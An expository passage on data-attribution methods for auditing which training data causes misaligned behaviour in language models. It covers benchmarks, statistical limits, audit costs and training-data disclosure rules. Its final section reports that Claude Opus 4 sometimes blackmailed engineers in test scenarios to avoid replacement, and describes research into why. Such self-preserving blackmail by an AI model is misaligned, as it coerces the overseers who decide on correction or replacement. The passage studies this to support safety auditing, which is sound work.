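Gradient methods can also fail to identify the documents behind a model's behavior when many documents contribute to it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* with a benchmark called CATT. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents taught each fact. Then they varied the number of documents per fact and measured recall, the share of those documents that a method placed at the top of its ranking.

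TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50, while EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents written in the same format as the questions reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout, partly because the invented names made the right documents easy to find by keyword.

Yu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how the methods combine tokens. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their contribution. The usual training loss makes this worse because its gradient for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Once a model has learned a fact so well that p = 0.99, the token that states it counts only a fiftieth as much as it would at p = 0.5.

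To fix this, they compute the gradients from a different loss, the negative log-odds −log[p/(1 − p)], which removes the factor. They then average the scores of only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, for example the top ten. Together, the changes raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In one case with 50 documents per fact and irrelevant look-alikes, recall rose from 0.01 to 1.00.

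However, recall and fidelity measure different things. If 50 documents are redundant, removing just one may change nothing, so a low score for each can be correct even though an auditor needs to find all 50.

The researchers checked the new loss by retraining on a separate benchmark of real facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered the model's accuracy by 8% with the old loss and 40% with the new one. For EK-FAC, the two changes together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Selecting the top tokens made little difference on this benchmark, so the best number of tokens seems to depend on the data. A real auditor wouldn't know the right documents in advance, so they couldn't use them to tune that number.

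### Retraining as the test

Researchers have applied attribution to much larger models than they have tested by retraining. Heo and colleagues, for example, compressed gradients for fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters. They compared their scores with retraining results only for GPT-2, and with EK-FAC scores for the larger models. Agreement with EK-FAC shows that the compression loses little, but the EK-FAC scores may themselves be wrong.

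| Work | Largest model studied | Largest model retrained to check predicted effects | Rank correlation in that check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 70 billion parameters | 124 million, small Wikipedia collection | 0.34–0.40 |
| Min and colleagues | 1 billion | 50 million, web pages | 0.36 |
| Deng and colleagues | 1 billion | 1 billion, fine-tuning | 0.28–0.67 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | 2 billion | 2 billion, fine-tuning | 0.97 |

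The high scores come from fine-tuning, and scores are about 0.4 or less when models are trained from scratch. No row covers pretraining a model with billions of parameters.

Retraining can also test whether a method identifies the right kind of text. Sindlinger and colleagues pretrained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact. They first checked that the model learned the construction or fact only when those sentences were present, which they could not have known without training a model that lacked them. They then tested whether influence scores identified those sentences. On average, the highest-scoring text was relevant, but it did not always contain the construction or fact.

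Testing a surrogate takes far fewer runs than fitting one, especially if the surrogate is good. By a standard approximation, distinguishing a true correlation of 0.4 from zero at z = 3 takes about 53 subset runs, while a correlation of 0.9 takes about eight. At the full price of a 6.9-billion-parameter run, the tests would cost about $2.9 million and $440,000, compared with $197 million for the pool of 3,600 runs.

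An auditor with one suspect list could spend less by adapting the earlier four-run test, which costs about $220,000. Two runs would leave out the highest-scoring documents, and the other two would leave out an equal number of randomly chosen documents from the same sources. If the behaviour falls by more than the seed noise, and only in the first pair, the list contains at least part of the cause.

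## Would the results be good enough for a safety audit?

A developer reading a safety audit will want to know whether deleting the documents it lists would have made the model safe, and whether anything else in the data needs fixing. An audit therefore usually has to show more than that the list contains part of the cause.

### Three claims an audit could make

Suppose a model gives misaligned answers to 8% of test questions, and an auditor suspects a data group R. The audit report could make three claims, each harder to support than the one before:

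- **Contribution:** R raised the rate of misaligned answers.
- **Prevention:** without R, the rate would have stayed below an agreed limit, such as 1%.
- **Sole cause:** no other part of the training data was responsible.

To support a contribution claim, a method has to get the direction of the effect right, but not its size. It also has to accuse very few innocent groups. If a share π of the groups is guilty, and the method accuses a guilty group with probability s and an innocent one with probability f, the share of correct accusations is

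πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

If 1% of groups are guilty and the audit detects s = 80% of them, the 5% false-alarm rate common in science would make 86% of accusations false. For 90% of accusations to be correct, the false-alarm rate f has to be below about 0.09%, which corresponds to a threshold of z = 3.1.

A prevention claim also depends on the size of the effect. A surrogate that doubles every effect could predict that removing R eliminates a behaviour when removing R would only halve it. Retraining the target model avoids this problem but takes several runs. Suppose four models trained without R give misaligned answers 0.5% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The upper 95% confidence bound for the average is 0.5 + 2.35 × 0.4/√4 = 0.97%, just under the limit of 1%.

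Even then, the claim covers only the average. If all four models are harmless, the chance that another run would produce a harmful one could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. Getting that figure down to 10% takes 29 harmless runs in a row.

To show that R is the only cause of the behaviour, an audit needs evidence about all the other data. If it can detect only effects of 0.1 points or more, 80 groups with effects just below that size could together produce nearly all of the 8%. Showing that the behaviour disappears without R is not enough either. A model might need both stories about deception from R and knowledge of how monitoring works from other data, and removing either would then eliminate the behaviour.

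Searching only part of the data can't support this claim either. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a search of 2.5 billion pretraining tokens for documents that influenced how two models solved simple mathematical problems. This is a reasonable way to learn what kinds of text help, but if 250 documents scattered through a 550-billion-token corpus had caused a behaviour, a random sample of 2.5 billion tokens would contain only about one of them.

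### Why a good correlation can produce false accusations

Suppose an auditor divides a corpus into 1,000 groups, whose effects on the behaviour follow a bell curve centred on zero. The auditor wants to find the ten groups that raise the rate of the behaviour most. The table shows how many of those ten the auditor should expect to find among the highest-scoring groups, at different correlations between the scores and the true effects.

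| Correlation between scores and true effects | Guilty groups among the top 10 | Guilty groups among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| 0.8 | 3.8 | 9.1 |
| 0.95 | 6.7 | 10.0 |

The best correlation gradient methods have achieved for language models trained from scratch is about 0.4. At that level, an auditor who blamed the top ten groups would be wrong about nine of them. Even at 0.8, the auditor would be wrong about most of them.

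The LDS is a correlation across random subsets rather than across groups, but the two are closely related. Let wᵢ be the true effect of group i and ŵᵢ the estimate. If the effects add up, every group enters each run independently with the same probability, and there is no seed noise, then

correlation across subsets = Σ ŵᵢwᵢ / √(Σ ŵᵢ² × Σ wᵢ²)

When the effects and the estimates both average zero, this is the ordinary correlation across groups. The table then also applies to the LDS, if we ignore the small difference between rank and ordinary correlations.

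The same LDS can come with a much more accurate list of suspects. Suppose the ten guilty groups have equal effects and the other 990 have none. By the formula, an LDS of 0.4 then means that the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.23 times a guilty group's effect. With a threshold of three standard deviations, an auditor would catch about nine of the ten guilty groups and accuse about one innocent group. An auditor therefore can't work out the rate of false accusations from the LDS alone, because that rate also depends on how much the innocent groups affect the behaviour, which will usually be unknown.

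Matlin and colleagues add that rank correlations can hide reversed signs and effects near zero. Suppose three groups truly change the rate by −2, 0 and +3 points, and a method predicts +1, +2 and +3. The rank correlation is perfect, even though the method predicts an increase for the first group, which makes the model safer, and for the second, which has no effect. They recommend reporting the sign, size and order of effects separately.

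### Five questions about evidence

Matlin and colleagues also distinguish five easily confused questions about training data. They wrote for developers deciding what to train on next, but the distinctions matter just as much in an audit.

| Question | Relevant evidence | What the evidence does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution estimates for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | That the same data will be useful in a later training decision |
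| What might explain the contribution? | The content and wording of the documents, compared with rival explanations | That the model really depends on the pattern a reader notices |
| Does the relationship predict new outcomes? | Predictions tested on evidence that played no part in making them | That a forecast of attribution scores predicts the effect of changing the data |
| Does changing the data help? | A comparison that isolates the change and also measures side effects | That the explanation behind the change was right, or that the change would work elsewhere |
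| How does the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account that links data, internal representations and behaviour | Which data would be best for future training |

The most direct evidence of whether data contributed to a behavior, or whether changing the data would prevent it, comes from changing the data and retraining. An auditor can do this without first explaining the effect. If removing a discussion forum makes a model less deceptive, that is evidence that the forum contributed, but it doesn't show why. The cause might be the forum's stories about AI, its general tone or a few posts that appear many times.

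Reading the top-ranked documents is a poor way to choose between such explanations. Matlin and colleagues report that the document scores in Coalson and colleagues' toxicity experiments mixed together ordinary function words, isolated odd tokens in harmless text, and toxic passages. Someone who read only the highest-scoring documents could have found a convincing explanation based on the wrong one of these.

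Predicting attribution scores can be misleading in a similar way. Suppose an auditor trains a classifier that accurately predicts the gradient scores of new documents. Its accuracy shows that the scores follow a regular pattern, but if the scores are wrong, the classifier has learned to reproduce the errors.

Unlearning trains a finished model further so that it forgets chosen material, which can take less compute than retraining without that material. Matlin and colleagues call it an imperfect proxy for retraining because the suppressed behaviour can return when the model trains on unrelated facts, and because unlearning can also damage nearby knowledge. An auditor could use it to identify training material that might be responsible for a behaviour, but not to confirm that it is.

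None of the five kinds of evidence supports a sole-cause claim by itself, because each concerns data that somebody has already picked out.

### How each workaround measures up

| Workaround | Contribution | Prevention | Sole cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small proxies | Probably, if a positive control works | No, because effects change with model size | No, because a small model may lack the behaviour |
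| Data groups | Yes, for the group's net effect | Yes, after retraining the target model without the group | No, because harmful and helpful documents can cancel out |
| Last-stage runs | Yes, for late data only | Only if the checkpoint lacks the behaviour | No, because every run shares the same pretraining |
| Gradient estimates | Only as a lead to test | No, because they predict retraining too poorly | No, because redundant causes can score near zero |

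Groups do best because they still involve retraining the model of interest, which the other methods avoid to save money. Gradient estimates have another weakness that matters for safety. Kowal and colleagues warn that influence functions applied to a single answer often rank training text that resembles the answer above text that caused the behaviour. An auditor who asks why a model wrote a blackmail message might get a list of stories about blackmail, even if something else was the cause.

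### An audit for about a million dollars

Combining these methods makes it feasible to audit a mid-sized model. For a target with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens, a training run would cost $55,000 at the October 2026 rental price. An auditor with the data and the training code could divide the corpus into 1,000 groups of similar size. One ready-made scheme sorts web pages into 576 groups by combining 24 topics with 24 formats, and Matlin and colleagues include it in a sample protocol.

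1. **Fix the question.** Before any training, the auditor writes down the test, the limit for a prevention claim, what will fill the gap when text is removed, and how much loss of general ability is acceptable.
2. **Nominate suspects.** The auditor ranks the groups with keyword searches, a language model judge and gradient scores, and keeps 100. Computing gradients for the whole corpus costs about as much as one training run, or $55,000.
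3. **Test the proxy.** A proxy that takes 175 times less compute might have 520 million parameters and train on 42 billion tokens. A positive control with four runs costs about $1,200.
4. **Screen the suspects.** The auditor trains 1,000 proxies for $310,000. Each suspect group enters each run with a probability of one half, and the other 900 groups are always present.
5. **Confirm with the target model.** The auditor removes all the groups that fail the screen together. Four runs use the full data, four leave out the suspect groups, and four leave out the same amount of randomly chosen text from the same sources. These 12 runs cost $660,000.

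The total is about $1.03 million, or $1.3 million at the median advertised price for the same chips. Neither figure includes staff, storage or any fine-tuning after each run. For a frontier model at $1 billion per run, the last step alone would cost $12 billion, so an audit of that model could produce leads but not confirm them.

The power of the screen depends on the seed noise. A regression on K groups removes the variation that the other groups cause, but it uses up about one run per group. If s is the standard deviation between seeds, the number of runs needed is roughly

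m ≈ K + z²s² / (β²α(1 − α))

If the screen is allowed a 5% chance of any false alarm among the 100 suspects and must detect a guilty group four times out of five, then z = 4.32. With 1,000 runs, the smallest effect the screen can detect this reliably is β = 0.29s.

The important comparison in the last step is between the two kinds of removal, because both shorten training or add repetition by the same amount. If s is two percentage points in the target model, the difference between two averages of four runs has a standard error of 1.4 points. A fall from 8% to 0.5% would be clear, but a fall of three points would not.

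An honest report of a successful audit might state that removing six groups lowered the rate from 8% to 0.5%, with an upper confidence limit of 0.97%, while random removals left it at 7.9%. It should also give the smallest effect the screen could reliably detect, the results on general ability, and what replaced the removed text. It should make clear that the finding applies on average to models trained with this recipe, and not necessarily to the copy people are using.

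### Causes missed at the start

A serious weakness of a staged audit is that later steps can't recover a cause the first step misses. In the bell-curve example, when the scores have a correlation of 0.4, the top 100 includes only about four of the ten groups that cause the behaviour. If the screen then detects 80% of those, the auditor confirms about three and misses about seven. The true result could be worse, because the steps can miss the same causes. If a behaviour depends on something that only large models learn, searching for obvious keywords and training small proxies could both miss its cause.

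False positives don't build up in the same way, because each later step tests the nominated groups again. Most of the 100 nominated groups will not be causes, and the screen should rule out nearly all of those. Compounding misses therefore weaken a claim that a group was the sole cause much more than a claim that it contributed.

The auditor doesn't have to leave the other 900 groups out of the screen, because one pool of runs can test every group at once. Varying all 1,000 groups raises the threshold slightly and uses up 900 more runs in the regression, so detecting the same effect of 0.29s takes about 2,160 runs. The screen then costs $670,000 instead of $310,000, and the whole audit costs about $1.4 million. If all ten guilty groups have effects at least that large, the auditor should find about eight of them instead of three. The nominations still help the auditor group suspicious documents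 together and decide which documents to read.

This requires extra runs, and each proxy now lacks half the corpus on average, which is further from the auditor's question. In addition, 1,000 groups form almost 500,000 pairs that could interact.

The last step is another safeguard because it measures how much of the behaviour remains. If the three groups the auditor found account for three tenths of an 8% rate, removing them leaves 5.6%. The auditor then knows that most of the cause is still in the data, though not where. This check fails when a behaviour needs two ingredients and the auditor has found only one, because removing that one stops the behaviour and leaves no sign of the other.

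### Who could carry out the audit

The audit needs the full corpus, the training code and about a million dollars of compute. Outsiders rarely have any of the three for a commercial model.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what it must contain. The summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, and names the main public datasets and the largest scraped websites. But its purpose is to help copyright holders and others to exercise their legal rights, and it leaves out most of what an attribution study needs:

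| What an auditor needs | What the template requires |
|---|---|
| The documents themselves | No details of specific works |
| The amount of text from each source | No exact mixture, only a total for each type of content in one of three broad ranges |
| All the websites | Names in the top 10% by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies |
| Private datasets | A general description, unless the dataset is publicly known |

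For text, the middle range runs from one billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000.

Published summaries can be vaguer still. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the amount of text as more than 10 trillion tokens and names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as one source. For the pages Anthropic's own crawler collected, it lists kinds of site, such as technical documentation and mathematics sites, and domain endings such as .com and .org. In its notice, the Commission asks for domain names in the form "example.com". An auditor couldn't use this summary to build even a rough copy of the training set.

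Compliance with the requirement to publish training-data summaries has improved. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries in January 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80, along with 46 models that appear to need a summary but lack one. It gives Apertus, an open Swiss model, an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Claude Opus 5 gets a C and a D+, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ and a D+. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025. California also requires summaries, but *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

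Regulators can ask for information that the public doesn't see. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documentation, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Documents could show whether a company had tested a suspect source, but they couldn't replace the test itself. To run one, an auditor would need the company to train models on its behalf or provide access to its data and computers. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, which might make such tests easier. The company could then train the models while the EU team chose which data to remove and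 checked the records.

Fully open models avoid the problem of access. OLMo 3's training data, code and intermediate checkpoints are public, so an outsider can remove any document and repeat any stage. The main obstacle is compute. At the prices used earlier, repeating every stage of the seven-billion-parameter version 12 times would cost about $7.3 million. Repeating only the last tenth of pretraining and everything after it 12 times would cost about $950,000. But the results would apply to OLMo 3, and an auditor could only guess how far they carry over to a closed model trained on different text.

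### Claims by laboratories about their own models

The companies that train frontier models have the data and the code, and some have used attribution internally. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* describes how Anthropic applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being replaced. Anthropic blamed pretraining text, saying it believed the "original source of the behaviour was internet text that portrays AI as evil" (Euronews, 2026).

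The supporting evidence appears mainly in a technical post by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered three explanations: the company's safety training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, other training had generalised badly, or the safety training had gaps that let the model fall back on what it learned in pretraining. They concluded that the gaps were largely responsible, since the safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats and included no tasks in which the model acts on its own with tools. Several experiments bear on this conclusion:

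- **Repeating part of the safety training.** A shorter post, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, describes a scaled-down version of the process on a smaller model. Misaligned behaviour fell only slightly and levelled off early.
- **Changing the AI's name.** Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers suggest that the model was then acting less like the character it had learned in safety training.
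- **Adding stories about good AI.** Training a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AI systems significantly reduced misaligned behaviour, although the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger set that also included documents about Claude's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.
- **Continuing with reinforcement learning.** Models that started out better behaved kept their lead, and the ordinary model also improved. The researchers take this as evidence against the two explanations that blame later training.

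Together, these results make it plausible that the behaviour came from the pretrained model and that safety training failed to remove it. The reinforcement learning experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because it used only tasks aimed at making the model harmless, so it couldn't show whether training on other tasks, such as coding, had encouraged the behaviour.

The evidence about particular text is much weaker. None of these experiments removed the stories about evil AI from the training data. Adding good stories could improve a model's behaviour whatever had made it bad, just as better examples of ethical advice did in the same study. Tice and colleagues found that adding aligned documents had a much larger effect than filtering out text about AI. Their filtering result makes it more likely that such text contributed to Claude's behaviour too, but it comes from a different model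 and test.

Anthropic's published evidence makes it reasonable, though not proven, to claim that the stories contributed to the model's behavior. It doesn't support the claim that removing them would have prevented that behavior, and calling them the "original source" comes close to saying they were the only cause. Kutasov and colleagues are more careful, writing that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. A direct test would pretrain a smaller model with and without those stories, then give both versions the same safety training. Anthropic could do this without releasing any data.

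Causes in later training are easier to identify. In *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward signal in training. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking after OpenAI retired a "Nerdy" personality setting. The company then removed the reward signal and filtered training data containing words for such creatures. None of this required repeating pretraining. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.
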